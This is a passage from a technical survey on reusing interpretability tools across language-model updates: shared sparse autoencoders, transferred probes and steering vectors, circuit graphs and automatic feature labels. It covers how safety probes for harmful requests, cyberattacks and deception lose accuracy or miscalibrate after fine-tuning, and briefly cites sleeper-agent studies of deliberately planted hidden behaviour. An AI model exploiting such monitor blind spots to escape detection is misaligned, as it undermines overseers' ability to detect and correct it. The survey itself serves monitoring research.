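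$$L = \|N_u(\hat{h}) - N_u(h)\|^2 + \|z_u - c\|^2$$

Here c is the average position of the old models on the same text. The first term preserves the new model's information, and the second puts it where the existing tools can use it. This method therefore also needs the old models' activations, but on far less text. With 10,000 matched positions, the new model, OLMo-2-7B, could be paired with the right text 99.6 percent of the time, and using 100,000 positions didn't improve this. The extra text did improve reconstruction slightly, raising explained variance from 0.696 to 0.734.

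OLMo's two maps have about 25 million weights, compared with the 134 million needed to attach a model to SharedSAE. The total number of operations is harder to estimate because the training signal also has to pass through the shared networks.

The method works only on compatible models. Kim and colleagues rejected five of their nine candidates, including Gemma-3-4B, because they failed the linear test described earlier. No candidate scored near the cutoff, and using Qwen instead of Llama as the reference split the candidates the same way. The results below therefore cover only models that passed the test, and a laboratory can't assume that its next model will pass.

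A model that fails a linear test may still be possible to connect. SharedSAE includes a Gemma 3 model, although that model is smaller and the dictionary uses a later layer.

The fixed size of the common space is another limit. Several models with wider activations than the space lost a good deal of information when their activations were mapped into it and back. Explained variance was 0.59 for Qwen3-14B, compared with 0.98 for Qwen3-1.7B. A laboratory whose models keep getting wider would eventually need a larger space and would then have to refit every tool built on the old one.

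### Probes, an SAE and an explainer on the newcomer

Kim and colleagues trained probes for nine properties on the first four models and ran them unchanged on OLMo. They scored the probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one; guessing scores 0.5. The probes averaged 0.959 on OLMo, almost the same as their 0.966 on the original models. Probes trained separately in each original model's own activation space averaged 0.963.

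Some of these tests were too easy to be informative. The toxicity test uses online comments as positive examples and news articles as negative ones, so a probe can score 1.000 by recognising news articles. For refusal, sentiment, emotion and bias, both kinds of example come from the same dataset, and the average score on OLMo was about 0.91. The bias probe scored clearly lower on OLMo (0.853) than on the original models (0.956 to 0.988). A laboratory that reuses a safety probe this way should test it on the new model before relying on it.

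The shared SAE raised OLMo's prediction loss about three times as much as OLMo's own SAE did. The common space explains little of that difference, since mapping OLMo's activations into that space and back raised the loss by only 0.043 without the SAE, compared with 0.40 with the SAE. Even for the original models, which the shared SAE was trained on, it raised the loss 2.3 to 5.7 times as much as their own SAEs did.

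OLMo's loss rose the most, even though the SAE's reconstruction error (FVU) in the common space was lower on OLMo (0.106) than on any of the original models (0.132 to 0.145). Small errors in the common space can evidently have a large effect on the model once the activation is mapped back.

The last tool was a natural-language autoencoder, a trained explainer that describes activations in words. It was built for Qwen2.5-7B, so Kim and colleagues connected that model to the common space, translated other models' activations into Qwen2.5-7B's coordinates, and left the explainer unchanged. They then trained a text classifier to tell from the descriptions which of the nine properties the original text was meant to test. The classifier was right 95.3 percent of the time on Qwen2.5-7B's own activations, 88 to 94 percent on the original four models, and 84.9 percent on OLMo.

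OLMo's average masks a serious failure on sentiment. The classifier recognised at least 86 percent of the examples for eight properties but only 6 percent of those for sentiment. The sentiment probe worked well on OLMo (AUROC 0.968), so the information had reached the common space and was lost either in the translation to Qwen2.5-7B or in the description. Someone reading only the explainer's output would have little reason to suspect that anything was missing.

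Kim and colleagues also tested whether a model can continue its computation from an activation translated from another model. They replaced the last token's activation at the receiving model's middle layer with the translated one and ran the remaining layers. The predicted token matched the receiving model's usual prediction 72 to 88 percent of the time, while two unmodified models agreed 59 to 67 percent of the time. This result is more encouraging than Zhang and Xin's failed transfer between Pythia models, but the test was also easier because the receiving model kept its own activations for all the earlier text.

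### Concepts that the old models lack

A frozen dictionary can describe a new model only by using concepts learned from the old ones. This could be a serious limitation if the new model is more capable, since the concepts that make it more capable may be the ones a laboratory most wants to find. None of the tests above examined this directly. Their new models were similar in ability to the original ones, and explained variance on web text would hardly change if the dictionary lacked a few rare concepts.

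Joint training favours what the models share even before anyone freezes the dictionary, because a latent that helps reconstruct every model's activations reduces the loss more than one that helps with a single model. Jiralerspong and Bricken showed this with artificial data containing 2,048 known concepts, 102 of which belonged to only one of two models. Every design they tried learned the exclusive concepts later than the shared ones.

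The image models show a similar tendency. Thasarathan and colleagues found that only 23 to 38 percent of their shared latents had a close match in SAEs trained on a single model. The latents that fired together most often across models were the most likely to have a match. Some of the mismatch is normal, since two SAEs trained on the same model also learn many different latents. But several latents fired only for DinoV2, an image model trained without labels. These responded to perspective and depth, such as lines that converge in the distance.

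In SharedSAE, by contrast, Ognev and colleagues could confirm only 24 of 32,768 latents as responding in just one model, 21 of them in Gemma. This count doesn't show whether the four models share almost all their concepts or whether the joint vote and the loss kept model-specific concepts out of the dictionary.

A latent might also come to represent a different concept in a newly added model. More than half of SharedSAE's latents fire on fewer than 0.1 percent of tokens in every model, so many could be reused this way. Reuse would make the new model's activations easier to reconstruct, but the latent's old label would be wrong for that model. The median correlation between new and original models was as high as among the original four, which suggests that most latents kept their meanings, but the median can't rule out a few hundred exceptions.

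Jiralerspong and Bricken reduced the crosscoder's bias toward shared concepts by restricting 5 percent of its latents to the first model and another 5 percent to the second. The remaining latents can write to both. Their version explained as much variance as the standard crosscoder (0.817) and found more differences that affect behaviour. One latent in Qwen3-8B controls how far the model follows the Chinese Communist Party's line on sensitive topics, and one in Llama promotes American exceptionalism. A second comparison found a latent in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B that controls refusals to reproduce copyrighted text, a difference the researchers hadn't known to look for.

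They also tried to move each of these latents into the other model with a directly fitted linear map, but its effect on behaviour didn't carry over. Llama seems to have no matching direction that works the same way, though it may still contain information about the Communist Party's positions. A dictionary trained on Llama alone, then frozen, could therefore miss the latent that matters most for understanding how Qwen answers such questions.

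Reserved latents have drawbacks too. Most of those that Jiralerspong and Bricken found didn't correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour, so someone has to sort through them. Some of the narrower political latents appeared in only two of three training runs.

A laboratory could combine the two approaches by freezing the shared latents and their labels, then training a small reserved set of latents from scratch for each new model. None of these studies tried this. The reserved set might need far more text than the 3.9 million positions used to attach a model to SharedSAE, because Koriagin and colleagues' extra latents for specialised text could do harm when trained on fewer than 100 million tokens.

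## Transferring probes and steering vectors

Maps and shared dictionaries are worth the effort for SAEs because training a new SAE takes so much compute. Refitting a linear probe takes only minutes once the examples are labelled, so a laboratory with a new model has little reason to keep the old probe's weights. The more useful things to keep are the labelled examples, the choice of layer and probe design, and the tests of how far to trust the probe.

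### Where the effort goes

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind built probes that flag requests for help with cyberattacks. The team trained the probes on 3,175 examples but list more than 65,000 prompts for validation and testing. Roughly a third of these prompts are automatically altered versions of a smaller set of attacks, but cybersecurity experts had to select and label the originals.

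Designing the probes also took work. A linear probe that averages over all tokens missed 99 percent of the attacks placed inside very long prompts, because the average dilutes a short passage. The design Kramár and colleagues selected, which takes the highest average over any ten neighbouring tokens, missed 3 percent. Training on long prompts also solved the problem, but it cost 22 times as much as training on short ones, so not every production probe is cheap to refit. A design can be reused on another model even when the probe's weights can't. On public datasets with Gemma 2 9B, the best of the new designs had a median AUROC of 0.975, compared with 0.944 for ordinary logistic regression.

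The choice of layer also transfers fairly easily when expressed as a fraction of the model's depth. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) tried ten depths in each of three models from different families. In every model, the layer 44 percent of the way through had an average AUROC within 0.004 of the best layer's.

Kramár and colleagues ran their main experiments on a single model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, so those experiments do not show how often an update makes retraining necessary. Other researchers have tested this on open models. After an update, a laboratory can run the old probe unchanged, which requires only the new model's activations; fit a map between the models, which requires both models' activations on the same unlabelled text; or refit the probe, which requires the new model's activations on the old labelled examples.

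### Running the old probe unchanged

In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained probes on the chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 7B, then ran them unchanged on the same models after 12 kinds of update. Some updates only quantized the model. Others used LoRA, which fine-tunes a model by training small additions to its weights, or QLoRA, which does the same on a quantized model.

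| Update | Tests | Median change in AUROC | AUROC fell by at least 0.05 | AUROC ended below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization | 840 | −0.002 to −0.006 | 1.9% | 0% |
| LoRA | 1,440 | −0.037 to −0.038 | 43% | 14% |
| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 54% | 14% |

The tests aren't independent, since they include each probe at six layers and with five overlapping training samples. But the difference between quantization and fine-tuning is large and appears in both models.

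The frequency of large drops also depends on what the probe detects. They occurred in 57 percent of tests for personal information, 36 percent for harmful requests, 21 percent for high-stakes situations and 8 percent for a probe that separates requests a model should refuse from harmless ones that sound similar. One of the fine-tunes taught the models to remove personal information from text, which may partly explain the 57 percent figure.

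AUROC can understate how much an update damages a monitor that must keep false alarms rare. Across all the updates, the median AUROC for harmful requests fell by only 0.024, but at a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, the share of harmful requests that the probe detected fell by 10 percentage points.

In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) found much less damage after much heavier training. He trained probes for harmful requests on four base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, then ran them on two models derived from each: the developer's chat model and a reasoning model that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on 800,000 examples. AUROC changed by −0.011 to +0.027 on the prompts used to develop the probes, and by −0.015 to +0.053 on prompts from other sources.

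The choice of data may explain much of the disagreement. Tsatsos trained on XSTest, a set of 450 prompts that matches harmful requests with harmless ones containing the same alarming words. Duan used the same set for the refusal probe, which was the most stable of his four probes. A laboratory's probe for personal information may therefore fail on a newer model even if its probe for harmful requests still works.

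The probes still worked even though the direction from harmless to harmful prompts had turned by 17 to 35 degrees. If the two kinds of prompt form round clouds of equal size, and the line between their centres turns by an angle θ away from the probe's direction, the probe retains a share cos θ of their separation. That share is 82 percent at 35 degrees and zero at 90 degrees, as in the earlier example of a rotated model. On the reasoning models, the old probes retained 88 to 98 percent of the separation, somewhat more than cos θ, probably because part of the turn was in directions that don't affect the probe's score.

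A probe's old alarm threshold can stop working on a new model even when its AUROC is stable, because AUROC depends only on how the probe ranks the examples. When Tsatsos ran the probes at a fixed threshold on harmless prompts that sound dangerous, the probes raised false alarms on 29 to 42 percent of the prompts with the base models and 38 to 68 percent with the reasoning models.

For deception, Tsatsos cites work at Anthropic by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) on sleeper agents. A direction that detected one agent's hidden behaviour also worked on agents with different hidden goals if they shared the same base model, but it didn't work across base models. This is encouraging for reusing probes on fine-tuned versions of a model. However, researchers had deliberately built the hidden behaviour into these agents, so the result is weak evidence about whether a deception probe would still work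 after an ordinary update.

Steering vectors can fail to transfer even between models of the same size and architecture. *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* (2026) takes directions for six reasoning behaviours, such as restating the problem, from a 7B reasoning model and applies them to the chat version of Qwen2.5 7B. Only the direction for breaking a problem into subgoals had a noticeable correlation with its behaviour, and that correlation was weak (0.16). Steering with four of the directions at nine strengths had no consistent effect. However, the reasoning model was fine-tuned from a mathematics model, not from the chat model.

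### Carrying a direction through a map

The translated probes described earlier replace model A's activation with a prediction from model B's, h_A ≈ M h_B + m. For a probe with weights w and bias c, the score s becomes

$$s = w^\top h_A + c \approx (M^\top w)^\top h_B + (w^\top m + c)$$

A linear probe wᵀh_A + c trained on model A can be transferred to model B using a map h_A ≈ M h_B + m. The new weights are Mᵀw and the new bias is wᵀm + c. Transferring a steering vector v from A to B requires a map in the other direction, h_B ≈ N h_A + n. Adding v to h_A changes the predicted h_B by Nv, since the constant n cancels out, so Nv is the steering vector for B.

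The two formulas are easy to mix up, but they give the same result only for a rotation. If B's activations are A's multiplied by 2, then N = 2 and M = ½. A steering vector of length 1 must be scaled to length 2 to have the same effect, while a probe weight of 1 must become ½ to give the same score.

The formula adjusts the bias, but the old threshold will usually still be wrong. A least-squares map can't predict everything in A's activations, so its predictions vary less than the real ones. If it captures a share R² of the variance in the probe's scores, their standard deviation is multiplied by √R². Suppose the scores on ordinary prompts follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the threshold is 1.5. The probe then flags about 6.7 percent of these prompts. With an R² of 0.36, the standard deviation falls to 0.6, so the threshold is now 2.5 standard deviations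 above the average, and the probe flags only 0.6 percent. The scores of harmful prompts shrink too, so many of them drop below the threshold without any change in the ranking.

To recalibrate the probe, the laboratory can run ordinary traffic through the new model and choose a threshold with an acceptable false-alarm rate. This needs few labels, because nearly all ordinary traffic is harmless, but measuring how many harmful requests the probe now misses requires labelled examples. Kramár and colleagues set their thresholds on validation data, counting a false alarm on ordinary traffic as ten times as bad as a missed attack.

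Sadeghi and Becker compared how well probes and steering vectors transfer among Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B. They fitted maps between the models on 12,800 neutral texts, then used them to transfer directions for truthfulness and sentiment from each model to each of the others. The transferred probes retained 81 to 91 percent of the native probe's advantage over guessing. If the native probe has an AUROC of 0.97, a transferred probe that retains 86 percent of its advantage has an AUROC of 0.90. It would wrongly rank about one in ten pairs of positive and negative examples, compared with one in 33 for the native probe.

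The steering vectors retained 44 to 93 percent of the native effect and did worse than the probes in 11 of 12 cases. Nine of the 12 cases were inconclusive by the criteria Sadeghi and Becker had set in advance, so the gap is a tendency rather than a firm result. But it fits the results of Chen and colleagues, whose translated probes worked about as well as native ones while their steering vectors often did much worse.

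A laboratory should also use separate directions for probing and steering. Within each model, the direction that best detected truthfulness changed the model's answers only 21 to 64 percent as much as the difference between the average activations on true and false statements did, when both had the same side effect on unrelated text.

Maps can also repair probes after fine-tuning. Duan fitted a map from the updated model's activations back to the original's, using unlabelled prompts, and ran the old probe on the result. This repaired the probe in all 111 tests where it needed repair, though the standard was fairly lenient, since the probe only had to regain half of the lost AUROC or rise above 0.70. For personal information, AUROC returned to between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 originally. Duan also reports that no probe needed its scores recalibrated, but a test based on AUROC couldn't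 have revealed the need, because AUROC measures only how a probe ranks examples and recalibration doesn't change the ranking.

### Directions across model families

Kim and Han (2026), in *Cross-Family Universality of Behavioral Axes via Anchor-Projected Representations*, avoid fitting a map for each pair of models. They run the same 300 prompts, called anchors, through every model. They then describe a direction v in model m by its cosine similarity with each anchor's activation, average these descriptions over the set S of old models, and convert the average into a direction for the new one:

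$$c = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{m \in S}\hat{A}_m v_m \qquad\qquad v_{new} = \hat{A}_{new}^\top c$$

Each row of Â is one anchor's activation, centred and scaled to length one, so the new direction is a weighted sum of the new model's anchor activations.

Kim and Han tested ten properties on five families, holding out one family at a time. For Llama, Qwen, Mistral and Phi, probes trained on the other families had an average AUROC of 0.95, and a ten-way classifier named the right property 83 percent of the time. For Gemma 2, the figures were 0.74 and 16 percent. As in the earlier tests of shared probes, several of the properties are easy to recognise from the source of the text. When the examples with and without a property came from the same dataset, results varied more, from 1.00 for sycophancy to 0.77 for emotion. Kim and Han also chose each model's layer by how well its labelled directions matched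 those of the other families, which makes the test somewhat easier than starting with an unfamiliar model.

On Mistral, changing the steering strength from −5 to +5 raised the refusal rate by 22 percentage points on one set of prompts and by 43 and 46 points on two others. These figures combine the effects of weakening and strengthening refusal, so the increase over the unmodified model is smaller.

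Gemma's failure may be due more to the method than to what Gemma represents. Sadeghi and Becker's fitted maps transferred probes to and from Gemma 3 12B about as well as between the other models. Cosine similarities can depend heavily on a few very large entries in the activations, and a fitted map can correct for these. Kim and Han tested Gemma 2, however, so the comparison isn't direct.

According to Sadeghi and Becker, Oozeer and colleagues (2025) have also used affine maps and autoencoders to move steering vectors between model sizes and families. Kim and colleagues, whose shared probes worked well on a newly added model, cite the same work as evidence that some models are hard to align. *PRISM* (2026) fits its map from a smaller model to a larger sibling using only benign prompts, so a laboratory could use it without collecting harmful examples for the new model.

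The failed transfer between Pythia models on multi-step reasoning questions shows why none of these maps should be judged by similarity alone. When Zhang and Xin put the larger model's own activations back through the same procedure, that model's score didn't change, so the procedure didn't cause the failure. Mapped activations from the wrong question did about as badly as those from the right one, which suggests that the larger model could use very little of what the map preserved.

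When Zhang and Xin added a small amount of the mapped activation to the original instead of replacing it, the score was 9.3 percent, compared with 8.8 percent with nothing added, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Adding an activation is closer to steering than replacing one, but the larger model had already processed the whole question, so the smaller model's activations could add little information. The experiment therefore doesn't rule out transferring a steering vector, which only has to push the model in one direction.

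### Refitting on old labels

If a laboratory still has its labelled examples, refitting is usually the best choice. Across 42 of Duan's tests, retrained probes recovered a median of 98 percent of the lost AUROC. In Tsatsos's experiments, old probes transferred well, but probes trained on the new model still scored 0.006 to 0.033 higher. A map is more useful when the labelled examples are gone, for instance because they contained private messages that the laboratory had to delete.

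Refitting assumes that the old labels are still correct. That holds for labels that describe only the text, such as whether a user's message asks for help with a cyberattack, but labels for whether a model knows the answer to a question can change with the model. Sadeghi and Becker labelled 4,000 trivia questions by whether each of their three models could answer them, and the labels agreed only moderately between models (a Cohen's kappa of 0.56 to 0.65, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). If a laboratory trained a "doesn't know" probe for its new model on the old model's labels, many of those labels would be wrong.

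Examples written by the old model can also go out of date even when their labels are correct. A deception probe might be trained on replies in which the old model lies, but the new model may phrase its lies differently or reason at greater length first. The evidence for this is indirect. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) tests steering vectors for ten traits, such as a liking for a particular animal. Steering a model towards a trait made it better at predicting text it had written while showing that trait, but helped less with text from another model. This suggests that the same trait affects different models' writing in partly different ways. In a small comparison by Duan, fine-tuning lowered AUROC by 0.082 for probes applied to the model's replies and by 0.030 for probes applied to prompts.

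A laboratory can keep its old prompts, have the new model write replies, and label a sample of them. At ten seconds per reply, 1,000 labels take a person less than three hours. Some of these replies should go into the test set, because a probe that has learned patterns specific to the old model's replies will still do well on those replies.

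## Whether circuit maps carry over

A laboratory can refit a probe to a new model quickly because the labelled examples used to train it don't depend on the model. Circuit maps have no such reusable examples. Most of the effort in making a map goes into training transcoders and then interpreting the result, so an old model's map is worth keeping only if it shortens that work on the new model.

### How to build an attribution graph

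The standard map made from transcoders is the attribution graph, which Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) describe in *Circuit Tracing*. They first replace every MLP with a transcoder that approximates it. This substitution alone is too inaccurate. With their largest set of cross-layer transcoders, an 18-layer model predicted the same next token as the original on only about half of the test prompts.

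For the particular prompt under study, they therefore add back whatever the transcoders missed, as separate "error" nodes. They also freeze the attention patterns and the normalization factors at the values the original model computed. The output on that prompt then matches the original exactly, and the direct influence of one latent on another is linear:

$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\; e_t^\top J\, d_s$$

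Here a_s is the strength of the source latent, d_s is its writing direction, and e_t is the target latent's detecting direction. J is the linear map that carries a vector from the source's layer and token to the target's, through the residual stream and the frozen attention. Suppose both latents are on the same token and J leaves vectors unchanged. If a_s = 4, d_s = (0.5, 0) and e_t = (0.6, 0.8), the influence is 4 × 0.3 = 1.2. The influences on a latent, plus a constant, add up to its score before the threshold.

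Even a short prompt can produce millions of such edges. Ameisen and colleagues keep the nodes and edges that most influence the output, directly or indirectly. This typically removes nine tenths of the nodes and loses about 20 percent of the behaviour explained. They then group similar latents, and strengthen or weaken some of them in the original model to check whether the graph predicts the effect. In one example, the model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph has paths from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to latents that promote each word's first letter.

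Because the attention patterns are frozen, the graph shows what information moved between tokens but not why it moved. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to attention patterns.

### What can change a graph

The two directions in the formula come from the transcoders, J comes from the model and its attention on the prompt, and a_s depends on the transcoders, the model and the prompt. For two latents on the same token, *Circuit Insights* (2025) splits the direct influence into the source's activation and the dot product of the two directions. Only the activation varies with the prompt, so a laboratory can reuse the dot product for every prompt as long as it keeps the same transcoders. On a new checkpoint, J and the activations change even if the transcoders stay the same.

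Circuit maps also depend on the prompts used to find them. *CircuitSteer* (2026) finds circuits in Gemma 2 2B by contrasting two sets of examples. When the researchers drew new examples from the same pools, the two sets of edges overlapped by 0.58 for sycophancy and 0.77 for another behaviour, where 1 means identical. Steering vectors averaged from the latents in each circuit were much more stable, with cosine similarities of 0.97 and 0.90, which suggests that individual edges are less reliable than an average over the circuit.

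### Reproducing a graph from another training run

SAEs trained from different seeds share only some of their latents, so their graphs might differ even on the same model. Li (2026) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* by training six pairs of SAEs from different seeds on layers 3 and 4 of Pythia-70M. Each SAE has 16,384 latents and keeps the 32 with the highest scores on each token. The graph for a pair is the matrix W = EJD, where D holds the writing directions of the layer 3 latents, E holds the detecting directions of the layer 4 latents, and J is the derivative of the model's computation between them.

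To rebuild run A's graph from run B's, Li wrote each of A's directions as a combination of up to 32 of B's, so that D_A ≈ D_B M and E_A ≈ N E_B. Substituting these gives

$$W_A = E_A J D_A \approx N\,(E_B J D_B)\,M = N\,W_B\,M$$

He scored the rebuilt graph Ŵ_A by how much of the original it reproduced, adding up the squared entries over all test positions:

$$\text{score} = 1 - \frac{\sum\|W_A-\hat{W}_A\|^2}{\sum\|W_A\|^2}$$

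A perfect copy scores 1, and a graph with no edges scores 0. Pairing each latent with at most one latent from the other run scored 0.22, while the combinations of latents scored 0.57. Much of the apparent disagreement between two graphs is therefore the same computation divided up differently.

That helps more with reconstructing a graph than with reading it. In a preliminary test, combinations of up to 2 latents scored 0.34 and combinations of up to 8 scored 0.46. A researcher can't easily attach an old label to a combination of 8 latents, let alone 32. Even with 32 latents, the fit missed Li's accuracy target for 76 percent of the detecting directions at layer 4.

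Real attribution graphs include only latents that fire on the prompt, so Li ran a second test on those latents in run A's graph. The combinations scored 0.85 when all of run B's latents were available, but only 0.47 when he masked run B's graph to leave only the latents that B had selected on the same token.

The loss came mostly from latents that had narrowly missed selection. Li calls the distance between a latent's score and the cutoff its margin. Suppose an SAE keeps two latents and the three highest scores are 5.0, 3.0 and 2.9. The third latent has a margin of −0.1 and counts as zero, but if its score rose by slightly more than 0.1, it would switch on at a strength of about 3 and the second latent would switch off. Adding back the tenth of run B's unselected latents closest to the cutoff recovered 73 percent of the loss, while adding back a random tenth recovered 11 percent. A laboratory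 that wants to compare graphs between runs should therefore save the latents just below the cutoff as well as those that fired.

The cutoff also causes errors within a single graph. On five public pairs of TopK SAEs, removing one latent changed which latents the next layer selected in 74 to 89 percent of cases, but a standard graph keeps the selection fixed. On one of these pairs, predicting the new selection reduced the median error in the latents' values from 0.739 to 0.121. But when Li put the predicted values back into the model, the more accurate ones gave worse predictions of its choice between singular and plural verbs (an error of 0.285, compared with 0.146).

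Li's seed test covers one very small model and two neighbouring layers, and it uses SAEs instead of transcoders. It is also easier than a transfer between models, because both runs share the same J. A successor model has a different J, so even perfectly translated directions wouldn't reproduce the old graph unless the new model computed the same thing.

Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) found in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* that many of the transcoder latents that reappear between seeds correspond to single MLP neurons. They trained pairs of TopK transcoders on layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B. At a width of 256K, about 20,400 latents had a close match in the other run, and 12,600 of these also closely matched one neuron. This makes sense because the neurons are part of the model and don't change when someone retrains the transcoder.

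Wider transcoders were less reproducible. Latents with a match accounted for 30 percent of all activations at a width of 32K, but 14 percent at 1M. Many of the other latents stayed close to their random starting directions, so longer training might help. However, Gerasimov and colleagues found that longer training didn't remove the instability in SAEs. Shabalin and Piotrowski note that JumpReLU transcoders, the kind in Gemma Scope 2, have a substantial number of reproducible latents that don't match neurons.

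### Different components, similar algorithm

Before attribution graphs, researchers drew circuits whose nodes were attention heads and whole MLPs. These circuits need no SAE or transcoder, so they don't vary with the training seed of such a tool. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) tracked such circuits in Pythia models of 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters over 300 billion tokens of training.

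In one task, the model has to complete a sentence like "John and Mary went to the store, and John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Some attention heads detect the repeated name, others use this to turn attention away from John, and "name-mover" heads copy "Mary" to the output. In Pythia-160M, one head became a name-mover after about 4 billion training tokens and abruptly stopped being one at 30 billion, but the model could still do the task. Another task is to find the next item in a sequence. Late in training, one head stopped doing this just as a head in a different layer got better at it.

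Tigges and colleagues tested whether the algorithm had changed by measuring what share of each step depended on the expected type of head. The share was generally above 50 percent, and above 70 percent for the final step, with no dramatic shifts after the circuit had formed. Larger models used much the same steps, though the 160M model lacked one type of head that the others used. A description of the steps would have stayed mostly correct even as a saved list of heads went out of date.

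They checked the algorithm this closely on only one task, which even small models can do. They warn that models might differ more on harder tasks, which may allow more than one solution.

### Between base and tuned versions

Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026) ran a more direct test on larger models in *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*. They studied how an irrelevant number in a prompt pulls a model's answer towards it, using 100 multiple-choice questions and the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. For each model, they ranked the connections between attention heads and MLPs by how much they influenced this effect and kept the top 5 percent.

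The base and tuned versions shared 64 to 66 percent of these edges, compared with the 5 percent expected by chance. To test whether the circuits were interchangeable, Owusu and colleagues ran a prompt without the irrelevant number, kept the circuit's activations, and replaced all others with activations from a prompt that included the number. A score of 1 means the circuit alone preserved the model's original preference for the right answer over the misleading one, and 0 means it preserved none of it.

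For low numbers, Qwen's base model scored 0.917 with its own circuit and 0.291 with the tuned model's. The tuned Llama fell from 0.408 to 0.166 with the base model's circuit. Transfer was often much better for high numbers, and larger circuits also transferred better. Still, sharing two thirds of the edges isn't enough to show that an old circuit works. Circuits for high and low numbers within one model overlapped only slightly more, at 66 to 71 percent, yet they transferred well.

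The experiments in *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* (2025) suggest looking for changes first in the middle layers. Fine-tuning added and removed edges mainly there and barely altered the earliest layers. Another option is to map only the change, as *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* does by treating the base model as a fixed medium that connects the new latents. Its graphs suggest that reasoning training reused base-model representations for backtracking, in which a model stops to reconsider.

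### Using an old graph as a hypothesis

Researchers can copy a graph to the new model, which assumes that its nodes and edges also exist there. Or they can use it as a hypothesis, drawing a new graph and looking for the same steps, wherever they now occur. The second approach needs new transcoders but doesn't require the latents to match.

Where a step occurs in one model family is a poor guide to where it occurs in another. Owusu and colleagues found the influence of the irrelevant number mostly in the middle and late layers of Qwen, but earlier in Llama. *What, Where, and How* (2026) likewise finds that a DeepSeek model processes code structure in early layers and a Qwen model does so in late ones.

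A description of the mechanism can be more useful than a map of its circuit. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) traced one mechanism, planning for a later word, through five Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Given "Someone who handles financial records is", a model should write "an" if it already represents the later word "accountant". Only the 14B model did this consistently. To find the responsible latents, they searched for ones active on the last token that either promoted the planned word or had it in at least 5 of the 10 examples that activated them most strongly. This rule doesn't specify a particular latent or layer, so they could apply it to every model.

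The 4B and 8B models also had such latents, even though they often wrote "a". Multiplying the latents' activations by five made the right article much more likely in the cases these models had got wrong. Someone relying on a graph from the 14B model would therefore have been right that these latents affected the choice of article in the smaller models, but would have overestimated how well they worked.

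Hypotheses drawn from one model family have had mixed results in others. Earlier research on Claude 3.5 Haiku found that it chose a rhyme in advance and wrote the line to fit. Hanna and Ameisen found that Qwen3 models often identified a rhyme early but didn't shape the rest of the line around it. By contrast, Shabalin and Piotrowski found eight clear examples, in one layer of Gemma 3 4B, of latents that track the position in a line of text, another mechanism known from Haiku.

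Nobody seems to have measured how much researcher time a known circuit saves. Tigges and colleagues suggest that studying small models could reduce the computation needed for larger ones, but they don't estimate the saving. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) proposes grouping a graph's nodes automatically to save labour. A useful experiment would time researchers as they explain the same behaviour in a new model, with and without the old graph. It should also count wrong explanations, since someone who expects a particular mechanism may overlook a different one.

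### Open tools and the models they cover

Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a public library for making these graphs, with a browser interface on Neuronpedia. The library, *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025), can also change latents to test a graph. By default it includes at most 7,500 latents and processes them in batches of 256, so a graph takes about 30 batches of backward passes. Gemma 2 2B runs on a free cloud GPU. Once the transcoders exist, a new graph takes so little compute that there is not much reason to copy an old one.

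The documentation for version 0.5.0 lists these transcoders:

| Model | Single-layer transcoders | Cross-layer transcoders |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | Yes | Yes |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Yes | Yes |
| Qwen3, 0.6B to 14B | Yes | Not listed |
| Gemma 3, 270M to 27B, base and chat | Yes | Not listed |
| GPT-OSS 20B | Not listed | Yes |

One of the library's demonstrations runs base-model transcoders on the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, so a laboratory can at least try reusing transcoders this way before training new ones.

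Circuit tracing is less well supported on newer models. Neuronpedia lists SAEs for Gemma 4, Qwen3.5 and Olmo 3, but *circuit-tracer* needs transcoders. Libraries such as *CLT-Forge* (2026) help researchers train their own cross-layer transcoders. Training them may be hardest for mixture-of-experts models, which have many more neurons in each layer. Shabalin and Piotrowski recommend that a transcoder have at least four times as many latents as the layer has neurons, which they say rules out transcoders for these models in practice.

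## Reusing feature labels and trained explainers

A suite of sparse autoencoders has millions of latents, and each is only a numbered direction until it has a label. When a laboratory moves to a new model, it may be able to keep some of its old labels. It may also be able to write new labels with an existing explainer, a model trained to describe activations in words.

### How automatic labelling works

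*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) describes an open pipeline for the labelling method outlined earlier. One language model describes the passages that activate a latent, and another tests the description. The test matters because a language model can find something in common among almost any set of passages.

One such test is detection scoring. Suppose a latent has the label "chess", and the judge model receives 20 passages, of which 10 activate the latent. Using only the label, it picks out 9 of those 10 and wrongly includes 1 of the others, so it classifies 90 percent of the passages correctly, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The score depends on the choice of passages. If the latent activates only on chess openings and the other 10 passages are about cooking and tax, "chess" will score as well as "chess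 openings", although it is too broad.

Paulo and colleagues also introduced intervention scoring, which changes a latent's strength and tests whether people or models can interpret the effect on the output. It explained some latents that other methods missed.

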